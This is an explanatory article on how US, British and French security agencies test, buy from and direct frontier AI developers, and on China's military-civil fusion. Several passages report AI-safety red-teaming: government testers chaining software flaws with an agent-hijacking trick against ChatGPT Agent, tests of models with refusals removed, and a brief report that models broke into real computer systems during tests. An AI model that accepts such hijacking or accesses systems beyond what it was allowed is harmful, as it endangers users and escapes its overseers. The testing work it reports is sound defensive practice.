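# Security agencies, frontier AI developers and China's military-civil fusion

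## What do "national-security engagement" and "military-civil fusion" mean?

National-security engagement here means the dealings between companies that build AI models and the parts of government that fight wars, gather intelligence and guard against attack. Companies let officials test new models before release, sell software to armed forces and intelligence services, accept help against foreign hackers, and sometimes act under government orders. Military-civil fusion is the Chinese government's strategy for getting the country's civilian and military sectors to share technology, staff, facilities and money. The two subjects are connected because American officials have described the Chinese strategy as a threat, and some American military writers want the United States to respond with a similar strategy.

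### Frontier developers and general-purpose models

A frontier developer is a company, in any country, that trains AI models at or near the highest level of general capability. In California's law SB 53, the term covers anyone who has trained or begun to train a "frontier model". According to *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a guide to the statute by the law firm Goodwin, this means a broadly trained, widely adaptable model that was trained using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million have extra duties.

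That threshold no longer covers every model at the frontier. Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of the American company Anthropic, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less computing than the threshold. A model's capabilities are therefore a better guide than a count of operations, particularly for Chinese companies, which work under American restrictions on advanced chips.

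Training has two main stages. In pretraining, a computer adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, until the model predicts an enormous body of text well. Kaplan describes the second stage, reinforcement learning, as teaching the model to solve science problems, write code and act as a helpful and harmless assistant. Neither stage has to specialise the model for one kind of work. The result is general-purpose AI, which CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities* describes as models that can do a wide range of tasks.

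One such model can serve a hospital, a hacker and an army. It can summarize a patient's file for a doctor or a week of intercepted messages for an intelligence officer. It can also look for flaws in the software that runs a hospital's scanners, whether for a technician who wants to repair them or an intruder who wants to get in. Each pair of tasks uses the same skill with different instructions, data and connected software. Criminal groups and state-associated attackers already use general-purpose models in their operations, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*.

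The Potomac Institute quotes a definition from American law under which products and services are "dual use" when they can meet both military and non-military requirements. Lorries and satellite photographs are dual use too. Building a weapon or a command system around an AI model still takes sensors, secure networks and extensive testing, and the model's developer may have no part in that work.

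When a model runs only on its developer's servers, the developer can refuse a customer, filter requests or close an account. An open-weight model is one whose developer has published its trained parameters, so anyone, including an army, can run it without the developer's help.

### The agencies and the companies

"Security agencies" covers armed forces, defence ministries, intelligence services and the government bodies that test AI for security risks. The largest in the United States is the Department of Defense (the Pentagon), which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. The National Security Agency, an intelligence service within the Pentagon, intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks. Both jobs involve finding flaws in software and codes, which is one reason the agency is interested in capable models.

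The American testing institute is tiny by comparison. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), within the Commerce Department, and is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Until recently it was the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI); "super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for all artificial intelligence. The mandate on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page includes making voluntary agreements with developers, running unclassified tests for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and working on evaluation methods with the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies. CAISSI must also compare American systems with those of adversaries and ensure American "dominance" of international standards, so its staff have a duty to promote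 national advantage as well as measure danger.

ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, put CAISSI's budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. The story also reported that CAISSI had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. CAISSI still issues guidance. NIST, for example, is taking comments until February 2027 on a draft about measuring "uplift", the extra ability AI gives someone attempting a task.

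The British counterpart is the AI Security Institute, a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It has £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff and access to leading models before release. Its interim director, Adam Beaumont, was previously chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. In 2025 the government renamed it from the AI Safety Institute and announced a partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory, according to Silicon Republic's *UK's AI Safety Institute renamed to reflect new focus*. Ministers told Parliament that the institute would test models from any country, open or closed.

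In China the central military actor is the People's Liberation Army (PLA), the armed forces of the Chinese Communist Party. Its suppliers include state-owned arms conglomerates, universities and "nontraditional vendors", a term that *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) uses for companies that do not themselves report state ownership. But the three researchers, who work at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), think many of these vendors almost certainly have indirect, informal or hidden state ties. The Pentagon publishes the 1260H list of firms that it identifies as Chinese military companies operating in the United States.

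The main American frontier developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google (through Google DeepMind), Meta and xAI. Microsoft also builds models and supplies much of the industry's computing. The best-known Chinese developers are DeepSeek, Alibaba (maker of the Qwen models), Moonshot AI (maker of Kimi) and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI). Z.ai released its GLM-5.2 model with open weights in June 2026, and the American institute then assessed it, according to NIST. Anyone can download open weights, so a download by a PLA or American military unit would not show that Z.ai had a relationship with either military.

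### Tester, customer, protector, director

Governments deal with these companies in four roles. As testers, they examine models for dangerous abilities or weak safeguards. In May 2026, the American institute, CAISI, signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let it evaluate models before public release, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. It already had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic from August 2024, which it has since renegotiated to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. By May the institute had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that were still unreleased. Developers often provide versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, because a refusal doesn't show whether the model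 could have fulfilled a dangerous request. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings.

As well as testing models to learn about them, a state can be a customer and pay to use them. The Pentagon awarded contracts to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in July 2025, according to an Asia Times report citing a Congressional Research Service paper. The PLA also buys AI. McFaul and colleagues counted 1,560 organisations that won at least one of its AI-related contracts in 2023 and 2024.

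As protector, the state defends developers and the public against theft, sabotage and attack. A model's parameters are stored in computer files, which a foreign intelligence service could copy. Security agencies can warn a company of intrusions or advise it on defences. CAISSI's mandate includes producing guidelines for securing AI systems and searching adversaries' models for "backdoors", which are hidden means of access or control. Protection tends to involve secrecy, since agencies share much of what they know about threats only with people who hold a security clearance.

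A director tells a developer what to build, release, withhold or supply. It may use a statute, a licence, a secrecy order or a threat to the company's business. One American instrument is the supply chain risk designation, a legal finding that a supplier endangers national security. The designation bars the supplier from some or all defence work. Whether Chinese law makes the state a director of every technology company in the country is disputed.

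In practice the roles overlap. Officials who test a model without safeguards also learn what it could do for their own side, and a very large customer can make demands that sound like orders. In a current example, two former officials said that CAISSI had been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to an Associated Press story carried by ABC News. Critics feared that the White House might alter or mute the institute's findings in deference to the industry, while others thought the closer tie could bring it more prominence and money. Each role still needs separate evidence, because an American company does not arm anyone by submitting a model for testing, nor does a Chinese company by registering its model with a regulator.

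### Integration and fusion

Civil-military integration is the general term for sharing technology, staff, facilities and money between a country's civilian and defence sectors. Americans were advocating it long before the present rivalry with China. Congress's armed services committees requested the Office of Technology Assessment's *Assessing the Potential for Civil-Military Integration* (1994) when defence budgets were falling and the arms industry had become separate from the commercial one. The office defined integration as uniting the two industrial bases into a single national base, in which common technologies, labour, equipment or facilities meet both defence and commercial needs. For example, an army might buy goods off the shelf, or a factory might make military and commercial items on one production line. The office expected integration to save money, but less and more slowly than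 earlier studies had suggested. It also found that much of the defence industry was still isolated after a decade of legislation to open it up.

Spin-off is the flow of military technology into civilian use, as when the internet grew out of Pentagon research. Spin-on is the flow of civilian technology into military use. Most military use of frontier models is spin-on, because commercial companies built the models first. Tang notes in *New Five-Year Plan Could Boost PLA Combat Power* that the Chinese government seeks both, and that in its plan for 2026 to 2030 it promises "green channels" to speed up spin-on. Tang takes this as a hint that civilian firms still have trouble getting their technology into military use.

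Military-civil fusion is China's national strategy for civil-military integration, which Hu Jintao introduced in 2007 and Xi Jinping later made a priority. CSET's *The 13th Five-Year Special Plan for S&T Military-Civil Fusion Development*, a translation of an official Chinese plan, includes its translators' explanation of the phrase as a two-way exchange of technology and other resources that strengthens both the military and civilian sides. *China's Evolving Conception of Civil-Military Collaboration*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, contrasts it with an older, more limited Chinese policy that aimed to combine the sectors without merging their planning so thoroughly.

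Integration happens in many countries, and military-civil fusion is the Chinese government's programme for it. A Chinese company that sells software to the PLA is taking part in integration, but it is harder to establish whether the fusion programme led to the sale. McFaul and colleagues say it is unclear whether Beijing's policy explains the new suppliers they found.

The term "military-civil fusion" is no longer a reliable sign of the policy. *The Staged Death of China's Military-Civil Fusion*, a 2026 article in The Diplomat, points out that China's latest five-year plan never uses the term, although the Communist Party's charter still lists the strategy and provincial offices still carry it out. It concludes that Beijing hid the policy rather than abandoning it. In the United States, President Trump's May 2020 proclamation barring some Chinese students and researchers from entering the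 country defined fusion as the acquisition and diversion of foreign technology for the Chinese military. This definition omits the domestic exchange at the centre of the Chinese one.

### Three claims and the argument that joins them

People discussing national-security engagement and military-civil fusion often conflate three claims: that a state uses AI for war, that its companies help it do so, and that two states are racing each other.

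Military use is easy to document on both sides. According to RAND (2026), the PLA regards AI as central to "intelligentization", its term for building AI into operations and strategy. The PLA aims to match or surpass the American military by mid-century. *China's AI Arsenal* (2026) describes the drones, uncrewed ground vehicles and autonomous jets in Beijing's parade of September 2025. The Pentagon is building AI into Joint All-Domain Command and Control, which uses software to sort incoming information so that commanders can decide faster. The plan extends to nuclear command and control, as *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) recounts.

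None of this shows that frontier developers are involved. An army can write its own software or buy it from established arms makers. The Pentagon scheme's industry partners include Lockheed Martin and Booz Allen Hamilton, neither of which is a frontier developer. In McFaul and colleagues' data, eleven of the PLA's top fifteen AI suppliers were state-owned enterprises or defence-affiliated research institutions.

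Two armies with willing suppliers are in a race only if each side moves faster, or accepts more risk, because of what it believes the other is doing. Game theorists have modelled this situation. Arms-race framing means describing AI development as a contest between states in which falling behind is the chief danger. People can adopt this framing whether or not a race is under way.

Together, the claims form an argument in three steps: the rival's companies serve its army, so ours must serve ours, so neither side can slow down. Vice President Mike Pence made the first claim in October 2019, when he said that companies in China "must share their technologies with the Chinese military", and Secretary of State Mike Pompeo repeated it in a speech on Silicon Valley three months later; *The Staged Death of China's Military-Civil Fusion* quotes both. CNAS (2021), another Washington think tank, described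 fusion as a key driver of US-China technological competition. The second claim appears in *Modernization and the Military-Civil Fusion Strategy*, a paper from the US Air Force's Air University, which urges the United States to strengthen its own fusion strategy. The third follows from the first two, because if each country's industry supplies its armed forces, a pause by either looks like a military concession. A Chinese official could make the same argument, starting with the Pentagon's contracts as evidence. If both governments accepted it, they would be in a security dilemma, in which one state's defensive measures look threatening to another, whose response leaves both less secure.

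Each link can fail separately, and the following sections test them in turn. The first depends on what Chinese law requires and what Chinese companies do. The second is a policy judgement, which would not follow automatically even if every Chinese developer worked for the PLA. The third depends on whether rivals can agree on limits and check that the other side keeps them. American competitors have at least begun to discuss this. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers adopt common limits on their models until they can better understand and monitor them, and Kaplan replied in December by publishing Anthropic's own measurements. Agreeing on limits and checking them would be much harder for two governments with armies than for two companies under one government.

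## What do frontier developers and security agencies do together?

Most joint work between American frontier developers and security agencies depends on promises that a company can withdraw. Developers choose to hand over unreleased models for testing, and the safety commitments that six companies made at the White House in September 2026 have no legal force. The government also works with developers through contracts, which are legally binding, and since June 2026 President Trump has used its buying power to limit what a supplier can refuse or switch off.

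### Testing before release

The August 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic gave CAISI, the American testing institute, access to major new models before and after release. Testing before release gives developers time to fix weaknesses, and testing afterwards lets officials examine the product people use. Google, Microsoft and xAI joined in May 2026 and accepted reviews of cybersecurity, misuse and wider national-security risks, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026). No federal statute requires any of these companies to take part.

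Britain's AI Security Institute also works by agreement with developers. In November 2024 it and its American counterpart published the results of joint pre-release tests of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, covering biology, hacking, software development and the model's safeguards. In September 2025 OpenAI said it had given the British testers unreleased prototypes of its safeguards and the written reasoning of the models that monitor for misuse, along with models that had the refusals removed. Each government pays its own testers, and the British institute has a much larger budget than the American one.

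On 2 June 2026 Trump created a second American testing channel, centred on the National Security Agency (NSA), through Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order directs federal agencies, but participation is voluntary for companies. The NSA's director uses a classified set of tests to decide how capable a model must be at hacking to count as a "covered frontier model". A developer can ask officials whether a model still under development meets the threshold. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", which the developer and the government can choose together. This early release is meant to let the operators of critical infrastructure strengthen their defences before attackers have the same tool.

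An earlier draft asked for 90 days of access, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). The cut to 30 days is smaller than it looks, because the 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model. If the public launch comes weeks later, officials will have had the model for more than a month by then.

The order also moves some of the testing from a civilian body to an intelligence service. It does not name CAISSI, but it requires the NSA and two other departments to consult several officials, including the director of NIST, CAISSI's parent agency. The new channel covers only hacking, so it does not replace CAISSI's work on biological and chemical dangers.

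Trump's order expressly rules out using this scheme to create a mandatory licence or clearance for new models. But the law firm Ropes & Gray, in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), describes the scheme as voluntary "in form" and notes that it has secret benchmarks and a government-managed review period. A later president or Congress could make these compulsory without having to set them up first.

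Outsiders cannot judge how voluntary the scheme is in practice. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reported that officials finished the detailed framework by the 1 August deadline but would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

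The day before, 28 advocacy groups, ranging from the Center for American Progress on the left to Americans for Prosperity on the right, had asked Trump to release the framework. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), the groups accept that some details may need to stay secret but argue that the standards, requirements and structure should be public. They object that early access could give officials the power to deny or restrict the public's access to a model, and that a framework seen only by the largest companies could entrench them at the expense of smaller and open-source developers. The June order grants no power to block a release, so the first objection depends on what the framework adds to it. The second holds even if the framework is otherwise harmless, because small developers cannot prepare for tests without seeing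 the rules.

Companies also have a commercial reason to cooperate. In *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, Tucker (2026) reported in August that technology companies were pitching ideas to keep their federal contracts, while lawmakers attacked the administration's approach as "ad-hoc". A company that sells to the government may lose business if it declines a voluntary test, even though no law penalizes refusal.

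### Protecting models from theft

Three days after the executive order, Trump signed a second directive, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It mainly covers how the armed forces and intelligence services buy and use AI, but one clause offers developers help with their own security. It gave the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the NSA and the director of national intelligence 120 days, until 3 October 2026, to form partnerships with "willing" companies.

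Agencies may share intelligence on threats with AI developers, run mock attacks with their staff, and help them vet employees and strengthen the physical and digital security of data centres. They may also do security research that companies cannot do alone. The memorandum compares the technical support to what arms manufacturers already receive, so a company could get a defence contractor's protection without making anything for the armed forces.

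One of the threats it names is "malicious distillation". In distillation, a developer trains its own model on the answers of a stronger one, which is much cheaper than developing the same abilities from scratch. The copier only has to ask the stronger model a very large number of questions, and doesn't need to steal its parameters. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Sharing information is useful because a company can see suspicious traffic on its own service, while an intelligence agency may know who is behind it or that the same group is targeting a competitor.

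Security agencies and AI developers can also work together to protect software that a capable model could attack. The June executive order gave the Treasury 30 days to set up a clearinghouse with the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the civilian body that defends federal networks. AI companies and infrastructure operators can join voluntarily. The clearinghouse coordinates the search for software flaws, confirms that they are real and decides which to repair first. Without coordination, several teams might use similar models to find the same flaw while more dangerous ones went unrepaired.

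Under the same order, officials must make defensive tools available to rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, including covered frontier models where appropriate. The order provides no new money, but the White House budget office must find out whether existing grant programmes have funds available for applicants developing AI tools to find software flaws.

In *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, an article for the Arms Control Association, Klare (2026) sees a "more cautious, custodial stance" in the two June directives than the administration took at first. That description fits the executive order better than the memorandum, because most of the memorandum's instructions are meant to speed up the adoption of AI in military and intelligence work.

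### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with six companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia (mainly a chipmaker), OpenAI and SpaceX (which had bought xAI in February). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with CAISSI, did not sign.

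The accord has four layers: technical controls on the models, an internal team to monitor them, an independent audit and supervision by the company's board. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* reports that the signatories' commitments are "morally binding" and leave room for later federal legislation. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president used the launch to praise the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. Basu (2026) bluntly summarized the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

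The accord originally had no dates. The administration's AI task force adopted a charter in October (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). On 3 December it met the companies and agreed a timetable (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a schedule for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to have held a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

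Under these controls, companies must monitor their models' alignment, meaning whether they behave as intended, so that the models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to a White House statement quoted in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. Earlier in the year, models from several developers had broken into real computer systems during tests. Officials and companies also repeated the government's view that recent AI discoveries in cryptography posed no immediate and widespread threat, although the NSA had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause such research.

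These dates make it possible to catch a company that does nothing, but they are much less useful for judging quality. A company can meet the December deadline by hiring an auditor, and Stan points out that the auditor has no deadline for finishing. Each company also sets its own minimum standards, so two companies could comply while holding their models to quite different limits.

Under the accord, officials ask and companies agree, which is the mildest form of government direction. But these officials also have other powers over the companies. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, is one of the vice chairs. Both represent agencies that buy AI.

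On the same day, Trump signed an executive order that made "super intelligence" the official term for AI, but it added no safety duties. The law firm Wiley explains in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026) that existing statutes, regulations and contracts keep their wording unless someone changes them separately. The order also starts work on a new legal definition, which could eventually change what federal law covers. For now, the binding safety duties on American frontier developers come mainly from state laws such as California's SB 53.

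### What the Pentagon buys

The Pentagon's best-known purchases are the 2025 agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Each had a ceiling of $200 million, which led to headlines about an $800 million programme. A ceiling is the most that the government may pay, and the initial commitments were far smaller. When the Pentagon announced OpenAI's agreement in June 2025, a month before the other three, it committed just under $2 million at signing, about 1 per cent of the ceiling. Neither figure shows how much OpenAI eventually received.

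OpenAI's agreement was a prototype deal under the Pentagon's "other transaction" authority. Congress created this authority so that the armed forces could try new technology without most of the ordinary procurement rules, which deter companies that have never sold to the government. If a prototype succeeds, the Pentagon can move to a larger production contract without holding another competition. The prototype money therefore matters less to a developer than the position it gains for later sales.

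Larger-scale everyday use began in December 2025, when the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a website that offers commercial chatbots to its roughly three million military personnel, civilian staff and contractors. Google's Gemini was the first model on the site. The Pentagon soon announced that it would add xAI's Grok and OpenAI's ChatGPT, and by February 2026 it had reported more than a million users. They use the site for unclassified work, such as drafting documents, summarising regulations and analysing images. Most of this resembles ordinary office work, so the number of users is weak evidence of AI's role in combat.

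Work on classified networks is more sensitive because they hold intelligence reports and operational plans. These networks are separate from the public internet, so a supplier has to install its model on approved government or cloud computers. Anthropic entered this market early, in November 2024, through a partnership with the software company Palantir and Amazon's cloud business. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight AI companies to put their products on its classified networks, according to the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). The fact sheet does not include the companies' names or any prices.

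Trump's June memorandum set the terms for later deals. It gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies until early October to change their buying procedures so they could quickly adopt the most advanced models from several suppliers. The stated aims were to avoid dependence on a single company and to close the gap between models the public can use and those available to national-security staff. Agencies may also adapt open-source models or build their own where commercial products are unsuitable.

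A stricter provision requires agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system on which the armed forces depend, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. This could affect routine maintenance, because developers regularly replace their models and adjust their safeguards. An update that made a model refuse more requests might improve safety for the public but count as degradation for a military user.

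The memorandum also orders agencies, as far as the law allows, to end contracts with companies that have repeatedly acted against its policies. The rule covers subcontractors too, so a developer can't avoid it by selling through a larger defence firm. Agencies can grant exceptions for up to a year when they need a company for a mission, for testing or for sharing intelligence about threats. They must report each exception to the White House within 30 days.

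These rules bind officials directly, but companies only through their contracts. In *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), Crowell & Moring, a law firm that advises contractors, expects the policy's main principles to become contract requirements. The policy also bars the government's security agencies from using AI for censorship, ideological bias or unlawful surveillance. But the memorandum creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court, so a citizen or supplier who thought an agency had broken these limits would need to rely on another law.

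People, as well as software, move between frontier developers and security agencies. The Army commissioned executives from Meta, OpenAI and Palantir as reserve lieutenant colonels in June 2025. In his memorandum a year later, Trump ordered the creation of an "AI National Security Strategic Reserve", a group of experts from outside government whom officials can call on.

In January 2026 France's armed forces ministry announced a framework agreement with Mistral AI, the leading French developer. The agreement lets the armed forces, the ministry's departments and associated public bodies, including the atomic energy commission, use Mistral's models and services. The ministry's AI agency oversees the work, and the models run on French infrastructure. The ministry disclosed no price. Running the models itself gives France much of the independence that the Pentagon seeks through contract clauses,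 because a supplier cannot switch off a model on someone else's computers. Buying from a domestic company also makes the ministry less dependent on American suppliers.

### How company rules on military use changed

Several of the American deals would have broken the developers' own rules a few years earlier. Until January 2024 OpenAI's usage policies banned both "weapons development" and "military and warfare". The company then deleted the second phrase and told users not to "develop or use weapons". The change allowed military work that did not involve weapons, such as cybersecurity. By December 2024 OpenAI had agreed to work with Anduril, an American arms maker, on systems that defend against drones. This suggests that it thought the remaining ban allowed some defensive uses. Its February 2026 agreement with the Pentagon went further and permitted "all lawful purposes", subject to safeguards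 that the company said would rule out mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons.

Google's restriction dated from 2018, when employees protested against the company's work on a Pentagon programme for analysing drone footage. Its AI principles then listed applications that it would not pursue, including weapons or other technologies "whose principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury to people". In February 2025 Google removed the whole list. The new principles promise "appropriate human oversight" and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. They describe how Google should build products, but no longer give engineers a list they could use to rule out particular ones.

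Meta kept its licence's ban on using its open-weight Llama models for "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage", but made exceptions. In November 2024 it announced that American defence and security agencies, along with contractors such as Lockheed Martin, could use Llama. It soon extended this permission to close American allies, and in 2025 to several European and Asian governments and NATO. Meta has a legal claim under the licence against anyone else who uses the models for military purposes, but it has no practical way to stop them.

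Anthropic also made exceptions, announcing in June 2024 that selected government agencies could use Claude for "legally authorized foreign intelligence analysis", including warning of possible military action. It kept its restrictions on disinformation, censorship, malicious hacking and "the design or use of weapons". A year later it introduced Claude Gov, a set of models for national-security customers that refuse less often when handling classified material. Early in 2026 the company insisted on excluding mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons rather than accepting all lawful uses. The resulting dispute led the Pentagon to label it a supply chain risk.

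OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic all moved towards military work, but only OpenAI and Google showed this in their public policies, by rewriting rules that applied to everyone. Meta and Anthropic kept their general bans but gave chosen governments different terms. By 2026, OpenAI's most important limits on military use were also in a contract, and the public can read only the passages that the company or the Pentagon releases.

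## Does working with security agencies make frontier AI safer?

Security agencies have helped developers block some dangerous requests and fix some faulty safeguards. Supporters of closer ties argue that governments have secret information that companies lack, know how foreign spies work, and can test a model without a financial interest in its release. Critics answer that agencies have interests of their own, and that a model can pass every national-security test while harming people in ways the tests don't cover. Much of the evidence is hard to check because companies and agencies choose what to publish.

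### Nuclear secrets

Under American law, information about how to design nuclear weapons is secret from the moment someone produces it, even outside government. This makes it hard for a developer to know whether its model reveals such information, because its staff may not recognise a dangerous answer. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that maintains the country's nuclear weapons, employs people who would recognise one.

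Since 2024, NNSA specialists have tried to get dangerous information out of Anthropic's Claude models. In August 2025 the agency and the company announced a classifier, a separate program that reads conversations with Claude and sorts those about nuclear subjects into harmless and concerning ones. The NNSA drew up a list of warning signs, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. Anthropic then tested the classifier on more than 300 artificial prompts, and the NNSA checked the results. This did not require the agency to share weapon designs or the company to share its users' conversations.

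The classifier was 96 per cent accurate in preliminary testing, according to Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI*. It missed about one dangerous prompt in twenty and raised no false alarms. But the test was small, and even a classifier that raised no false alarms on 300 harmless prompts could, at 95 per cent confidence, have a true false-alarm rate of up to about 1 per cent, or 10,000 false alarms in a million harmless conversations. Once in use, the classifier flagged some innocent conversations, including ones about news from the Middle East.

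Anthropic promised in *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership* to share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, so that other developers could copy it. But outsiders cannot repeat the test, because neither the prompts nor the NNSA's list is public. They can see Claude refuse a question, but without the secret knowledge they can't tell whether the question was dangerous, or whether a more dangerous one would have got through.

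Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer and chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, which is critical of the AI industry's power, doubts that the NNSA's tests of Claude were a sound basis for the classifier. She told Wired in October 2025 that if Claude's training data contained no sensitive nuclear material, the agency's results would be weak evidence of how thorough its questions were. Her objection weakens any claim that Claude would be dangerous without the classifier. The classifier may still be a sensible precaution, since a later model might work out sensitive nuclear information that was not in its training data.

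The argument from secret knowledge is also weaker outside the nuclear field. Many experts on dangerous pathogens work in universities and companies, and a developer can hire them without a government's help.

### Theft of model weights

The classifier is no use if a thief copies Claude's weights (the model's parameters). The thief can run the model on private computers without the classifier and retrain it to stop refusing requests.

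In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND identified 38 ways to steal a model and proposed five levels of security, each defined by the attacker it should stop. Level 1 should stop amateurs, and level 2 professional hackers who put moderate effort into an attack. Level 3 should stop criminal syndicates and insiders, level 4 the routine operations of the most capable state hackers, and level 5 their highest-priority operations. The researchers recommended storing fewer copies of the weights, limiting which employees could access them and using hardware that keeps them encrypted while the model runs. They judged that level 5 was not yet possible and would require help from national-security agencies.

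Protection has improved since then, but companies have given the public little evidence that it would stop a determined state. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced stronger security with its Claude Opus 4 model, including limits on how fast data could leave the computers that held the weights. The company aimed these measures mainly at criminals and other non-state attackers, and excluded the most sophisticated state hackers from their scope. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that more than a year later some American intelligence officials still feared that China could steal the developers' research on breaking encryption. In December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had tightened security around their most capable models, but gave no details that would let outsiders judge it.

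Companies can do some of the work of defending themselves against state thieves. Google rebuilt much of its own security after Chinese hackers broke into its network in 2009, and large cloud companies now employ teams that track foreign intelligence services. But a company cannot intercept a foreign agency's communications to learn that an attack is coming, or check a job applicant against classified records. President Trump's June memorandum told agencies to offer these kinds of help.

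Agencies also lose secrets. In 2016 and 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools stolen from the NSA. Attackers used one of them in WannaCry, a computer worm that disrupted British hospitals in May 2017. A developer that shares its weights or research with an agency therefore creates another place they could be stolen from.

### Faults found by government testers

One of the clearest examples of government testers finding something a company had missed came in 2025, when CAISI, the American testing institute, examined ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer on a user's behalf. CAISI found two security flaws that OpenAI's engineers at first thought were useless to an attacker because of other protections. It combined the flaws with a trick for hijacking the AI agent, and the attack worked about half the time. The attack could have let an intruder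 control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day.

Testers do better with more access. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes how the company gave American and British government testers the scores that its safety classifiers assigned to each attempt, so they could see which attacks came close to working. Anthropic also kept in daily contact with the testers during critical phases. It concluded that long collaborations uncover more complex weaknesses than single evaluations.

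In April 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute published tests of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated company network that took 32 steps to compromise completely. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The institute cautioned that the network had no defenders responding to the intrusion. The tests did not uncover a fault in the model, and Anthropic had already restricted access to it because of its hacking skill. But the tests gave the public a measurement of that skill from a source other than Anthropic.

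Private testers could do some of this work. Anthropic pays members of the public who find flaws in its safeguards, and describes such programmes as a complement to government tests. Officials have an advantage when a test requires classified knowledge, and they are more independent because developers do not pay their wages. But their independence is less useful to the public if they keep the results secret, and CAISI has stopped publishing its research.

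The NSA's testing is even more secret. VandeHei reports that the agency examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and occasionally delays their release, and that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models". If this is right, officials have been using a power that Trump's June executive order did not give them. VandeHei does not name the models and could not establish why the administration hides this regulation. The rejections might have prevented serious harm, but outsiders cannot weigh that against the drawbacks of delaying a useful product.

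### What counts as safety

Khlaaf's larger complaint is that security agencies and frontier developers have together narrowed the meaning of "AI safety". In *Mind the Gap* (2024), she, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker argued that policymakers worry about AI helping someone build a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon, but pay too little attention to armies already using AI for surveillance and choosing targets. They also argued that using commercial models for these purposes is risky because the training data contains personal information that an enemy could exploit.

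Official mandates partly support this. The British government announced in 2025 that its institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, and CAISI concentrates on cyber, biological and chemical dangers. A model that wrongly flags welfare claimants as fraudsters could pass both bodies' tests.

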